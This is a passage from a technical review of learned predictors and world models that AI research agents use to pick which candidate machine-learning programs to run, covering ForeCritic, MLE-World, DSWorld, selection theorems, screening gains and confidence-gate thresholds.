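Lee and colleagues started from the overconfident decision model Kev-9B. They froze the main network and trained only the pointer head and a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. They split the 18,438 pairs collected by Zheng and colleagues into 5,000 for training, 250 to choose the best version, 250 to fit T, 500 for an internal check and 12,438 for the final test. Each training pair appeared once in each of four rounds, in one of three text formats and in either order. This makes it harder for the model to rely on layout or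 position.

Accuracy on the final test rose from 54.5% to 79.4%. With every task weighted equally, it rose from 54.6% to 72.7%, so ForeCritic does better on the tasks that supply most of the pairs. Its probabilities were close to calibrated even before the team fitted T. Training on executed pairs does not guarantee such a gain in accuracy. The team had fine-tuned an earlier version of Kev with a different recipe and data split. On the 9,879 test pairs used to compare the two, that version was right 60.8% of the time and ForeCritic 79.9%.

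ForeCritic picked the right winner in 79.4% of pairs, while MLE-World predicted the right output for 77.9% of single programs, so the two figures are not directly comparable. ForeCritic also used far less data, with labels from only 895 programs.

### Why ForeCritic can beat the validation score

ForeCritic exceeds the 72.2% accuracy of validation scores, which Zheng and colleagues took as a ceiling, because its training labels come from test scores on the same 26 tasks. When validation scores are too high for one kind of program, such as the bike programs that rely on neighbouring hours, choosing by those scores repeats the same mistake. A predictor trained on enough pairs can learn that this kind of program loses on that task and use this to judge new programs of the same kind.

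ForeCritic may also have memorized individual programs. Its 5,000 training pairs are drawn from only 895 programs, so each program appears about 11 times on average, and the model could learn a rough ranking of the programs themselves. Only 501 of the 12,438 test pairs consist of two programs absent from training. On those pairs, ForeCritic was right 71.5% of the time, about the same accuracy as validation scores.

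A company that wants to predict next month's sales has no hidden test scores to train on, so it would have to use validation scores as labels, preferably from one fixed split. The predictor would learn any consistent errors in those scores. The margin over 72.2% is therefore weak evidence of how such a predictor would compare with real runs on a new problem.

### Why a predicted run adds no evidence

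The main theorem of Lee and colleagues is about choosing between given candidate programs. Let X be the predictor's input, which consists of the task, the data report and the programs. X usually doesn't fully determine which program wins, because the result also depends on random seeds and on details of the data that the report omits. Suppose that, given X, program 1 wins with probability η₁ = 0.7 and program 2 with probability η₂ = 0.3.

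A world model uses X to produce an imagined log and then picks a program. The log may vary from one attempt to the next, but this variation has no connection with what the real run will do. If the world model picks program 1 with probability π₁ and program 2 with probability π₂, its accuracy is

π₁η₁ + π₂η₂ ≤ max(η₁, η₂)

With π₁ = 0.6, this gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. No rule can exceed 0.70, and always picking program 1 achieves that without predicting a log. A larger model, more sampled logs or longer reasoning may move π₁ closer to 1, but nothing computed from X can raise the 0.70 limit. Averaging over all the choices an agent faces proves the theorem that no world model can be more accurate than the best direct selector with the same inputs. The same proof works for the expected score of the chosen program. Reasoning in words before answering also counts as a world model here,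 since it too is text computed from X.

Lee and colleagues state that the comparison is with an ideal selector that already has the right η for every pair. No trained model meets that condition. The theorem also does not establish how high the ceiling is for real programs, and it is unrelated to the 72.2%.

Their other results have similar limits. One shows that if the simulation of a run has H stages, each with an error of at most ε, the predicted value can be off by as much as Hε. For 20 stages with an error of 1% each, that is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the score directly avoids this build-up, but the proof does not show that the direct predictor's error would be smaller. Another result guarantees that ForeCritic's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the best possible, where ε is now the gap between its loss and the lowest achievable loss. That minimum is unknown, but if ForeCritic's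 loss of 0.433 were 0.03 above it, the bound would be √0.06, or about 24 percentage points, which is far too loose to show whether its 79.4% accuracy is near the best possible.

The warning about imitation is more useful in practice, because a team without executed pairs might train a selector on a language model's choices. Suppose program 1 wins 90% of the time, but the language model picks it in only 40% of its attempts. The language model is right with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. A selector that learns these frequencies perfectly and always chooses the program the language model picks more often will choose program 2 every time and be right only 10% of the time.

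### Frozen models that run small experiments

The theorem assumes that the predictor gathers no new evidence. A pilot run, which trains a candidate for a few minutes on part of the data, breaks this assumption because it is a small execution. Foster and colleagues tested predictors with and without pilot runs. They call both kinds AI Research Preference Models and build them from general language models without changing their weights, so information about past runs reaches the predictors only through the prompt.

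For the version without pilot runs, an automatic search over prompts raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.7% to 59.0% on 990 pairs that included near-ties. The best prompt it found instructs the model to act as a principal investigator dividing a computing budget, and not to penalize bugs that are easy to fix.

In the version with pilot runs, the language model can write and run code on the same kind of graphics processor that the agent uses. It typically trains simplified copies of the candidates, with less data or fewer rounds, and submits a summary of the results. In a final call, a language model reads the summaries and chooses a candidate. The model tended to stop its pilot runs early, so Foster and colleagues told it that it had 45 minutes, although the actual limit was five.

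GPT-5 predicted the winner correctly in 78.5% of pairs with five minutes of pilot runs, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Its accuracy with five minutes of pilot runs was almost 14 points higher than with none, a far larger gain than came from combining the arguments of three leading models. These percentages are not directly comparable with ForeCritic's because the tasks and the definition of the winner differ.

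### A model that fits the log and picks the worse program

Lee and colleagues also argue that training on whole logs can teach a model the wrong preference. Suppose a program's log has 11 yes-or-no entries. One entry records whether the program reaches a good score. It is yes with probability q₁ = 0.8 for program 1 and q₂ = 0.3 for program 2, so program 1 is better. The other d = 10 entries are unrelated to the score. They might record whether each round of training printed a progress message. Each is yes with probability m₁ = 0.1 for program 1 and m₂ = 0.9 for program 2.

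Now take a crude world model that has a single number θ for each program and uses it as the probability of a yes for all 11 entries. Training chooses the θ that makes the whole log most probable, which is the average of the 11 true probabilities:

θ₁ = (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1.8 / 11 ≈ 0.16

θ₂ = (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 = 9.3 / 11 ≈ 0.85

The model therefore gives program 1 a 16% chance of a good score and program 2 an 85% chance, so it always picks program 2. This lowers the expected score by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If ties are decided by a coin flip, program 1 wins 75% of the comparisons, so the model is right only 25% of the time, far worse than guessing. More data would not help, since these averages already use the exact probabilities. The same crude model trained on the score entry alone would learn 0.8 for program 1 and 0.3 for program 2, and choose correctly.

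The wrong choice occurs whenever d(m₂ − m₁) is greater than q₁ − q₂. Here the first quantity is 8 and the second is 0.5. Even one irrelevant entry would cause the wrong choice, because the first quantity would then be 0.8, which is still greater than 0.5.

The model in the example fails because it must use one number for every entry. With one number for the score and another for the progress messages, it would get both right. A language model has billions of parameters and can give each token its own probability, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not that it occurs in MLE-World. Lee and colleagues also cite a web-browsing agent that succeeded less often with a model's prediction of the full next page than with no prediction.

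Ko and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained several smaller variants of MLE-World on 49,791 programs from nine tasks and changed only what the model had to write. On the programs that all variants scored, a variant trained on only the score and the submission flag was within 10% of the real score in 90.0% of cases, compared with 89.0% for the variant that wrote the full record. The difference is in the direction that the theory of Lee and colleagues would suggest, but it is small, and each variant was trained only once. The score-only variant also gave a score less often, for 77.0% of the programs that had a real score, compared with 89.5% for the full-record variant.

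Adding the exception type and the score to the record seems to have improved the predicted log, raising the share of matching terminal outputs from 59.4% to 62.8%. So there is no sign that learning the log ruined the prediction of scores, although a 10% tolerance could hide the small errors that determine which of two good programs scores higher.

### DSWorld: good at errors, at chance on winners

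A second world model, DSWorld, did badly at choosing winners. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) published *DSWorld* in July 2026, three months before the ForeCritic paper, which all three also co-wrote. DSWorld predicts the effect of a single step in a data-science workflow, such as cleaning a table or training a model. A small router network first estimates whether the step needs little computation. If so, DSWorld runs the code. If not, or if the code exceeds a time limit, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicts the result.

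The training set has about 8,000 steps, each with its real outcome and a written explanation. Some steps come from agents working on real tasks. For the rest, a language model wrote operations on real tables, including deliberate errors, and the team ran them to get the real outcomes. The team trained the model with ordinary fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model predicts an outcome, compares it with the real one, writes down what it got wrong and predicts again. Training rewards accuracy in both attempts.

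On test steps from new data sources, DSWorld correctly predicted whether code would run in 95.0% of cases, compared with 71.0% for Qwen3-8B without the training. It identified the right type of error in 92.2% of cases, compared with 57.3% for the untrained model. But on 471 pairs of programs from Zheng and colleagues' collection, it picked the better program only 51.8% of the time, and the untrained model did so 50.7% of the time. With so few pairs, neither figure differs clearly from guessing.

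Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater difficulty of reasoning about algorithms, tasks and metrics, but the training data may matter as much. Many of the training steps only manipulate tables, and none of the training labels record which of two complete programs scored better on a test set. ForeCritic had 5,000 such labels from the same tasks it was tested on. DSWorld's result shows that skill at predicting errors does not carry over to choosing the better program, though a world model with ForeCritic's data might still succeed.

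### Whether reasoning first can still help

Under Lee and colleagues' definition, DeepSeek-V3.2 acts as a world model when it reasons before answering, and it was more accurate when it did. This does not contradict the theorem, because a real model may be well below the ceiling, and reasoning can help it use its inputs better. Training on real runs can also do this, and for models of ForeCritic's size it brought a far larger gain than reasoning did.

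ForeCritic answers without reasoning and has also trained on outcomes from the same tasks, so comparing it with the general models does not isolate the effect of either difference. Separating the effects would require training two copies of one model on the same pairs, one to answer at once and the other to reason or predict a log first. Lee and colleagues write that they would have liked to compare training signals and answer formats at equal scale.

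Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a similar comparison for research ideas in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave a model a research goal and descriptions of two methods, without code, and asked which would perform better on more benchmarks. They extracted the pairs and results from conference papers, using 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training cutoff. A separate component searched older papers for related findings and added summaries to the prompt.

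Wen and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77.0% by fine-tuning it on outcomes alone. They also had the model write chains of reasoning, threw out those that led to a wrong answer, and fine-tuned it on the rest, but accuracy was then about 48%, slightly lower than with no fine-tuning. They suspect that the chains were poor because GPT-4.1 was near chance before fine-tuning. If a model is mostly guessing, a chain may reach the right answer by luck. The result is a reason to train a weak predictor on outcomes first, but it doesn't show whether a stronger model could learn from its own reasoning.

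Wen and colleagues asked the model about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted the pair as wrong if the answers differed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so part of the rise to 77.0% may come from more consistent answers. The starting model also matters, since the same training raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

On 45 pairs from natural language processing, the full system was right on 29, and the majority vote of five human experts was right on 22. The system was right on 63.6% of comparisons between ideas from an unpublished project, a harder test because no paper about them existed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach with results from public leaderboards. Small fine-tuned models matched or beat the strongest general ones, but the paper does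 not measure how much they help in a workflow that generates ideas.

### Using predicted errors to revise a program

The theorem covers the choice between finished candidates. An agent also has to repair and improve them, and a probability of winning doesn't show it what to fix. Ko and colleagues tested how much predicted logs help with this. They took 153 points from recorded searches on the 17 tasks where the agent was about to draft, debug or improve a program. At each point, Qwen3.5-9B wrote four new candidates and MLE-World predicted their output. The team then ran and graded all the candidates to compare different uses of the same predictions.

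In the Fusion method, the language model reads the four candidates and combines their ideas in a fifth. On the 150 moments with complete results, the fifth program reached an average percentile of 14.0 on the human leaderboard when the model was given only the code, and 20.6 when it was also given the predicted output, a gain of 6.6 points with a standard error of 2.9. With the real output of all four candidates, the average was 20.4, so in this test the predictions were about as useful as real runs.

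Most of the gain came from an increase in valid submissions. The share of fused programs that produced one rose from 36.7% to 49.2%, and invalid submissions count as zero in the average. If the valid programs had been no better than before, this increase would still have raised the average to about 18.8, roughly 70% of the way to 20.6.

The gains from two other uses of the predictions are less certain and could be due to chance. Predicted output raised the average from 10.4 to 15.3 when the model revised one candidate three times in a row, and from 13.0 to 15.4 when a language model judged the four candidates in pairs. For the repeated revisions, Ko and colleagues also tested the short fields without the log, and the average was 12.3. The log itself may therefore help, but this difference is also within the noise.

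MLE-World's predictions can be useful to a real agent even if an ideal programmer would learn nothing from them. For example, the code and the data overview are enough to reveal a missing column, but Qwen3.5-9B evidently misses many such faults. MLE-World was also trained on half a million runs on these tasks, which the code-writing model never had.

At the same moments, nearly all the benefit of the predictions for selection came from avoiding broken programs, and hardly any from ranking the working ones. A random pick among the four candidates averaged 10.9. The average rose to 16.4 when the random pick was limited to programs that MLE-World predicted would finish with a score, or, if there were none, to the one with the lowest predicted risk of crashing. Picking the program with the best predicted score from the same group added only 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.8. Running all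 four and choosing by real validation score gave 19.8.

That result suggests that the two designs may complement each other. Only 26.1% of the candidates in this test produced a valid submission, so there were many failures for a crash predictor to catch. ForeCritic learned to rank programs from pairs that had all run successfully, so its training included no crashes. An agent would gain more from MLE-World if most of its code is broken, and more from ForeCritic if its code usually runs. It could also use MLE-World to discard the candidates likely to crash and ForeCritic to choose among the rest, but neither paper tests this combination.

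## How many candidates to screen for a given accuracy

An agent with a predictor can write ten candidates and run only the one that looks best. The gain depends more on the predictor's accuracy than on the number of candidates. Lee and colleagues calculate this gain in an idealized model in which all scores follow a normal distribution.

### From pairwise accuracy to expected gain

Suppose an agent writes ten bike programs whose test errors would average 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A program picked at random has an expected error of 0.45. The gain from screening is how much lower the error of the predictor's pick is, on average.

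In this model, each candidate has two scores. V is its test score, with the sign flipped where necessary so that higher is better, and S is the score the predictor assigns to it. Both are normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The standard deviation of V is σ, here 0.02. Candidates are independent.

Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy p, not ρ, but in this model each determines the other. The predictor is right about a pair if the difference between the two S values has the same sign as the difference between the two V values. These differences also have a correlation of ρ, and a formula from 1899 gives the probability that their signs agree:

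p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Solving for the correlation gives ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2)), with the angle in radians. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a correlation of 0, and 100% to a correlation of 1. DeepSeek-V3.2's 61.5% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

If a candidate's S is z standard deviations above average, its expected V is ρσz above average. With a ρ of 0.35, only about a third of its apparent lead is real. When the agent picks the highest S among K candidates, z averages e_K, the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain over a random pick is therefore

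gain = ρ · σ · e_K

For ten candidates, e_K is 1.54. The 61.5% predictor gains 0.35 × 1.54σ = 0.54σ, which lowers the expected bike error from 0.45 to about 0.439. A perfect predictor would gain σe_K, so an imperfect one achieves a fraction ρ of the best candidate's gain, as in Bansal and colleagues' conversion of R². Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much selection will improve the next generation.

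| How the agent picks | Accuracy | ρ | Gain from 3 | Gain from 10 | Gain from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% | 0.35 | 0.30σ | 0.54σ | 0.89σ |
| ForeCritic, programs absent from its training | 71.5% | 0.63 | 0.53σ | 0.96σ | 1.57σ |
| Running all and keeping the best validation score | 72.2% | 0.64 | 0.54σ | 0.99σ | 1.61σ |
| ForeCritic, all test pairs | 79.4% | 0.80 | 0.68σ | 1.23σ | 2.00σ |
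| Perfect predictor | 100% | 1 | 0.85σ | 1.54σ | 2.51σ |

Screening ten candidates with the 61.5% predictor gains about as much as running three and keeping the one with the best validation score. The agent saves two runs but has to write seven more programs. With the 79.4% predictor, the expected bike error falls to about 0.425, and an agent choosing by validation score would need about 22 runs to match that.

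### Why more candidates add so little

In a normal distribution, the chance that a draw lies more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as exp(−z²/2). The best of K draws lies near the level that one draw in K exceeds, so exp(−z²/2) is about 1/K and z is about √(2 ln K).

Lee and colleagues prove that e_K never exceeds √(2 ln K). Because the exponential function is convex, exp(t·e_K) is at most the expected value of exp(t × the maximum) for any positive t. That expected value is at most the sum of the expected values of exp(t × each of the K variables), which is K·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives e_K ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K).

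The actual value for a thousand candidates is 3.24, so screening a thousand instead of ten only about doubles the gain. Raising accuracy from 61.5% to 79.4% multiplies the gain by 2.26 for any number of candidates.

In Lee and colleagues' example, a 61.5% predictor needs 907 candidates to match a 79.4% predictor that screens eight. The stronger predictor has an e_K of 1.42, so the weaker one needs an e_K of 2.26 × 1.42 = 3.21, and 907 is the smallest number of candidates that reaches it. This number is very sensitive to the two accuracies, which come from different test sets. About 100 candidates would be enough if the weaker predictor were right 65% of the time, or if the stronger one were instead right only 71.5% of the time. The example therefore illustrates how poorly screening more candidates makes up for lower accuracy, but the 907 is too sensitive to plan a budget around.

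### How often the best candidate drops out

A predictor that compares programs in pairs can choose among eight of them in a three-round knockout. If the best program wins each match with probability p, it wins the knockout with probability p³. That is 23% at an accuracy of 61.5%, 37% at 71.5% and 50% at 79.4%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Doubling the number of programs adds a round and multiplies the probability by p again. With 64 programs, the best one wins the knockout 5% of the time at 61.5% accuracy and 25% of the time at 79.4% accuracy.

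The agent makes a false rejection whenever it discards the best program, but the loss is often small because the program it picks may be nearly as good. The predictor with 79.4% accuracy rejects the best of eight programs half the time, yet its pick achieves on average 80% of the best program's gain in the Gaussian model. The pick of the predictor with 61.5% accuracy achieves 35%.

The calculation applies the average pairwise accuracy to every match. The best program is usually further ahead of its opponent than in an average pair, which makes its matches easier to judge. But opponents in later rounds have already won matches, so they are probably harder to tell apart from the best program, and a predictor that underrates a program in one round will probably underrate it in the next. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank whole lists of programs. It put the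 best program first in 43.4% of lists of three, 35.0% of lists of four and 31.1% of lists of five. Its pairwise accuracy in the same test was 61.3%. By this calculation, two knockout rounds would keep the best of four programs 37.6% of the time, close to the 35.0% it achieved by ranking lists of four.

### Running the top few

An agent can also skip the last round of the knockout and run both finalists. The best of eight candidates then needs to win only two matches to be run. Its chance of being run rises from 23% to 38% with the 61.5%-accurate predictor, and from 50% to 63% with the 79.4%-accurate one.

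The agent must still choose between the finalists, and validation scores pick the better program only 72.2% of the time. With the weaker predictor, the chance of ending up with the best program is therefore 0.38 × 0.722 = 27%, slightly higher than the 23% from using the predictor for the final choice too. With the stronger predictor, the chance is 0.63 × 0.722 = 46%, lower than the 50% from using the predictor for every choice.

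The Gaussian model gives the same pattern for the ten bike programs. With the 61.5% predictor, running the top three and keeping the best validation score raises the gain from 0.54σ to about 0.88σ. The chance that the chosen program is worse than the average candidate falls from more than a quarter to about one in six. With the 79.4% predictor, the gain drops slightly, from 1.23σ to about 1.18σ, because the agent ignores the prediction once it has the validation scores. Weighing the prediction and the scores together would give about 1.29σ. These figures assume that the predictor and the run make independent errors. If both score the bike programs that rely on neighbouring hours too high, the extra runs help less.

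Zheng and colleagues compared running the top one and the top two candidates in ForeAgent, their version of AIDE, which writes ten candidates per improvement step and filters them with DeepSeek-V3.2. ForeAgent beat 73.9% of human contestants on average when it ran one candidate and 64.2% when it ran two. By the arithmetic, running two should work better with such a weak predictor. Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to noisy validation scores, which moved in the same direction as the test scores in 75.2% of steps with one run and 64.2% with two. But the averages against human contestants each cover only 15 searches on five tasks, with a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

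### Where the model fails

Real scores are limited because no program can predict the random part of bike demand, so the error cannot fall below some minimum. If scores were spread evenly between two limits, the best of ten would average 1.42σ above the mean, compared with 1.54σ in the Gaussian model, and the best of a thousand would average 1.73σ, compared with 3.24σ. The formula is therefore reasonable for ten candidates but overstates the value of very wide searches.

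Broken programs also distort the distribution because they score zero. A single correlation cannot measure both how well a predictor detects them and how well it ranks the working programs.

Candidates written for the same choice are not independent. In the test by Ko and colleagues with four candidates per choice, 26.1% of the candidates were valid. If they had been independent, at least one of the four would have been valid about 70% of the time. Running all four and choosing by validation score produced a valid submission only 47.1% of the time. Evidently, some choices had several valid candidates and others had none.

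Working programs may also resemble one another. Zheng and colleagues argue that current language models tend to write solutions that do the same thing in different code. The σ in the formula is the spread of scores within one batch, so if half the variance is common to the whole batch, σ shrinks to 71% of its overall value, and every gain shrinks with it. Accuracy may fall too, since similar programs are harder to tell apart.

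Accuracy can also differ widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, R² for GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on leaf classification. By the formula, the gain from choosing among ten ideas would be about 1.38σ on the first task and 0.22σ on the second. For Claude Opus 5.5, R² ranged from 0.94 on toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds. These values are rough because each task had only about 34 ideas, but an agent works on one task at a time, so its gain depends on the accuracy for that task rather than the average.

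The formula also assumes that the predictor gives each candidate one fixed score. A pairwise predictor may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so the winner of a knockout depends on how the candidates are paired. Its answer may also change when the two programs swap places in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested this on 91 pairs of newly written programs. ForeCritic chose the same program in both orders in 75.8% of the pairs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model, did so in 82.4%. At ForeCritic's rate, one or two of the seven matches in a knockout among eight candidates would depend on the order of the programs in the prompt. Averaging the predictor's probabilities over both orders removes that dependence but doubles the number of calls, and it did not make ForeCritic more accurate on these pairs.

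When a program's test score varies with the random seed, the correlation ρ falls and the spread σ rises by the same factor. Their product stays the same, so this variation matters less than it may seem.

### The cost of writing candidates

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to write the extra programs. In eight-hour searches by Ko and colleagues, plain AIDE wrote and ran 145 programs on average. When it wrote four candidates per step and ran only the one with the best predicted score, it wrote about 270 programs but completed only 68 steps. If both searches used the full eight hours, the time spent outside runs rose from about 34 to about 100 seconds per step. The average run also took twice as long, partly because MLE-World had filtered out many programs that would have crashed early.

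Suppose writing and judging one candidate takes a minute, and the agent runs one candidate per step. The gain per minute is then highest when the agent screens about 20 candidates per step if a run takes an hour, or four if a run takes three minutes. The predictor's accuracy, ρ, does not affect these numbers, because it multiplies the gain by the same factor for any number of candidates K.

Accuracy does affect the best number of candidates if the average candidate is worse than the program the agent already has. Suppose the current bike program has an error of 0.44 and new candidates average 0.45, which is 0.5σ worse. The predictor's pick beats the current program on average only if ρe_K is greater than 0.5. That takes three candidates with the 79.4% or the 71.5% predictor, eight with the 61.5% predictor, and more than 800 with a predictor that is right 55% of the time.

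## Deciding which candidates get a full run, a partial run or none

Once a predictor has judged a candidate, the agent can run it, discard it, or keep it in the search tree with a predicted score. It can also train the candidate briefly before deciding. A batch of four bike programs shows how the published designs differ. Suppose the best program so far has a measured error of 0.44, and the agent writes four revisions:

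- A adds the average demand for each hour of the week as an input.
- B trains the same decision trees on the logarithm of the counts.
- C replaces the trees with a large neural network that trains for many hours.
- D uses the casual and registered rentals as inputs. It will crash, because the test file lacks both columns.

### ForeAgent: one run per batch

ForeAgent changes only AIDE's improvement step. Lee and colleagues set out the procedure for their version, in which ForeCritic replaces DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge:

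1. The language model writes ten candidates.
2. The agent pairs them up. The predictor gives each program in a pair a probability of winning, which the agent adds to that program's running total.
3. If the winner's probability is at least 0.7, the agent drops the loser. Otherwise both programs stay in.
4. The remaining programs form new pairs. The rounds continue until one program is left or a round ends without a drop.
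5. The agent runs the remaining program with the highest total and adds its real output to the tree.

The four bike programs can serve as a small example batch. ForeCritic may well rate D highly, because the two rental columns add up to the count that the program has to predict and ForeCritic's training included no crashes. In the first round, B beats A with a probability of 0.62 and D beats C with 0.75, so only C drops out. In the second, D beats B with 0.55 while A has no opponent. No program drops out, and the tournament ends with totals of 1.30 for D, 1.07 for B and 0.38 for A. The agent runs D, receives the error message and can repair the program in a later step.

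Low confidence here only keeps a candidate in the tournament for longer and never leads to an extra run. The stopping rule is also weak when no first-round pair reaches 0.7, because the agent then runs the program with the highest probability of beating its single opponent, however poor that opponent was. On freshly written programs, ForeCritic reached 0.7 in about half of its judgments, so if the five first-round pairs were independent, all of them would fall short about 3% of the time. A later round with only one pair would end the tournament about half the time.

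### ForeCritic in AIDE and ML-Master: no runs until the end

Lee and colleagues used ForeCritic in AIDE and ML-Master to replace every run during the search. The agent starts with five drafts and treats one as the incumbent, the best program so far. At each step it selects a program by its usual rule, and the language model writes a revision. ForeCritic then estimates the probability p that the revision would beat the incumbent.

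AIDE adds the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to the node scores used by its greedy rule. A revision with a p of 0.6 gains 0.41, one with a p of 0.5 gains nothing, and one with a p of 0.25 loses 1.10. The program with the highest score becomes the incumbent. When the budget runs out, the agent runs the incumbent for the first time, repairs it up to twice if it fails, and submits it.

ML-Master passes p itself up the tree as the reward. Its original reward gave one point for any new best score, so using p better distinguishes likely improvements from doubtful ones, but p still doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

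Suppose the four bike revisions arrive one after another. A gets a p of 0.60 against the old best program and becomes the incumbent. B then gets 0.62 against A and replaces it. C gets 0.20 against B and is rejected. D gets 0.55 against B and becomes the incumbent, so AIDE goes on revising a program that cannot run. The agent discovers the missing columns only in the final run, which leaves it two attempts to fix D and whatever it has built on D.

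This design therefore needs a language model that rarely writes broken code. In eight-hour searches by Ko and colleagues, 83.8% of plain AIDE's runs crashed when Qwen3.5-9B wrote the programs. If the final program and both repairs failed independently at that rate, the agent would have nothing to submit in 59% of searches. With a 10% crash rate, that would happen in one search in a thousand. Lee and colleagues used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

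### MLE-World: predicted output in place of a run

Ko and colleagues' agent handles a batch as follows:

1. The language model writes four candidates, and MLE-World predicts the output of each.
2. A selection rule returns one program. The simplest, best-of-N, considers the candidates that MLE-World predicts will finish and write a submission file, and takes the one with the best predicted score. If all four look broken, a language model picks the least faulty.
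3. If the predicted outcome of that program is a timeout, the agent does not run it.
4. If its predicted score would be a new best, the agent runs it regardless of confidence.
5. In all other cases, the agent runs it only if MLE-World's confidence is missing or below a threshold. Otherwise AIDE stores the predicted output in the tree and bases its next repair or improvement on it.

Only programs with a real score can become the final submission. The alternatives to best-of-N include pairwise judging and the Fusion method.

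For the bike batch, suppose MLE-World predicts an error of 0.43 for A with a confidence of 0.80, and 0.42 for B with a confidence of 0.97. It predicts a timeout for C and a KeyError for D. Best-of-N selects B, and the agent runs it because 0.42 would beat the current best error of 0.44. If the best program already had an error of 0.41, the agent would accept the prediction for B without running it. If all four candidates had been predicted to fail as D was, AIDE could have started a repair from the predicted error message.

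The same batch therefore leads to a real crash in ForeAgent, a hidden fault in AIDE with ForeCritic, and a run of B with MLE-World. This assumes that MLE-World predicts the crash correctly, as it did for most but not all crashes in tests.

### Setting the gate

Raising the threshold makes the accepted predictions more reliable but leaves more pairs undecided. Lee and colleagues measured this trade-off for ForeCritic on their 12,438 test pairs. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

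| Threshold | Pairs decided | Accuracy on those pairs | Wrong decisions per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no gate) | 100% | 79.4% | 20.6 |
| 0.7 | 72.2% | 86.8% | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 38.3% | 95.2% | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 25.2% | 97.3% | 0.7 |

The best threshold depends on what happens to the undecided pairs. By these figures, ForeCritic is right on only about 60% of the pairs below a threshold of 0.7. An agent could run both programs in a pair and compare their validation scores, which identifies the better program 72.2% of the time on average. This comparison may be less accurate on the undecided pairs, since programs that are hard to tell apart in advance often have similar scores.

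Let w be the predictor's confidence in its choice and a the accuracy of a comparison by real runs. Let c be the resources those runs use, as a fraction of the loss from keeping the wrong program. The expected loss is 1 − w without the runs and 1 − a + c with them, so running is worthwhile when w is below a threshold of a − c. If a is 0.72 and c is 0.05, the threshold is 0.67. If a fixed data split raised a to 0.90, the threshold would be 0.85. When runs use so many resources that a − c falls below 0.5, the agent should always accept the prediction.

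The rule works only with calibrated confidence. Kev-9B, ForeCritic's starting point, was right only 63.5% of the time on the pairs where it was most confident, which made up 22.7% of the total. After Lee and colleagues rescaled its probabilities to match its accuracy, none of its choices had a probability above 0.6. The trade-off can also change with new programs. Of ForeCritic's 182 judgments of programs that ForeAgent had written for ten tasks, 49.5% passed the 0.7 threshold, and 80.0% of those were right. That is below the 86.8% in the table, but 90 accepted judgments are too few to measure the drop precisely.

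Ko and colleagues set separate thresholds for predicted successes and predicted failures because their run times differ so much. Programs that MLE-World predicted would succeed ran for a median of 115 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for those it predicted would fail. Running a predicted failure takes little time and gives the agent the exact error message, while skipping a predicted success saves much more time. The same confidence value also corresponds to different error rates for the two predictions, so keeping errors at about 15% required a threshold of 0.90 for successes but only 0.83 for failures.

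| Predicted outcome | Threshold | Running time skipped | Errors among skipped runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | 67.7% | 15.5% |
| Success | 0.50 | 99.6% | 17.8% |
| Failure | 0.83 | 55.9% | 15.0% |
| Failure | 0.56 | 87.7% | 19.9% |

Skipping a run counts as a mistake here if the run would have succeeded and the predicted score is off by more than 5%, or if it would have failed and the prediction gives the wrong error or cause.

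Ko and colleagues set the confidence threshold for predicted successes at 0.50, and almost all of them pass it. The agent therefore runs a program it expects to work mainly when the predicted score would be a new best. An underrated program gets no run, even if it would have been the best.

The thresholds came from three combinations, each tested with one three-hour search per task. All five selection rules did best with a success threshold of 0.50, but the results were noisy. When the language model revised one candidate repeatedly, the mean percentile on the human leaderboard was 47.2 with a failure threshold of 0.56 and 20.9 with 0.83. The change in threshold is probably too small to explain that difference. The evidence is stronger for the general policy of skipping most predicted successes than for the exact thresholds.

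Ko and colleagues tested whether confidence selects the right runs by replacing it with a coin flip in the best-of-N agent. They kept the required runs of new bests. The two versions reached almost the same percentile, but the confidence gate used 19% less running time. They conclude that the saving depends on which runs the gate skips and not only on how many. However, the two gates skipped different numbers of runs. With the confidence gate, an average search added 115.5 programs to the tree and made 23.7 real runs, about one for every five programs. The coin flip ran half of the cases left to it. A random gate that also ran only one program in five would be a fairer comparison.

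Skipping every program predicted to time out can save hours, because a real timeout blocks the search for the whole time limit. But MLE-World correctly predicted a timeout for only 61.7% of the programs that did time out, its lowest accuracy for any outcome. If it wrongly predicts a timeout for C, no run will correct the mistake, and the agent may lose a strong network that would have finished in time.

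### A bonus for uncertain candidates

Best-of-N always takes the best predicted score, so if MLE-World underrates a promising kind of program, the agent may never find out. Ko and colleagues' fifth selection rule, UCB (short for upper confidence bound), adds an exploration bonus. Its purpose resembles that of the second term in ML-Master's search formula. The agent picks the candidate with the highest value of

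v + β · u

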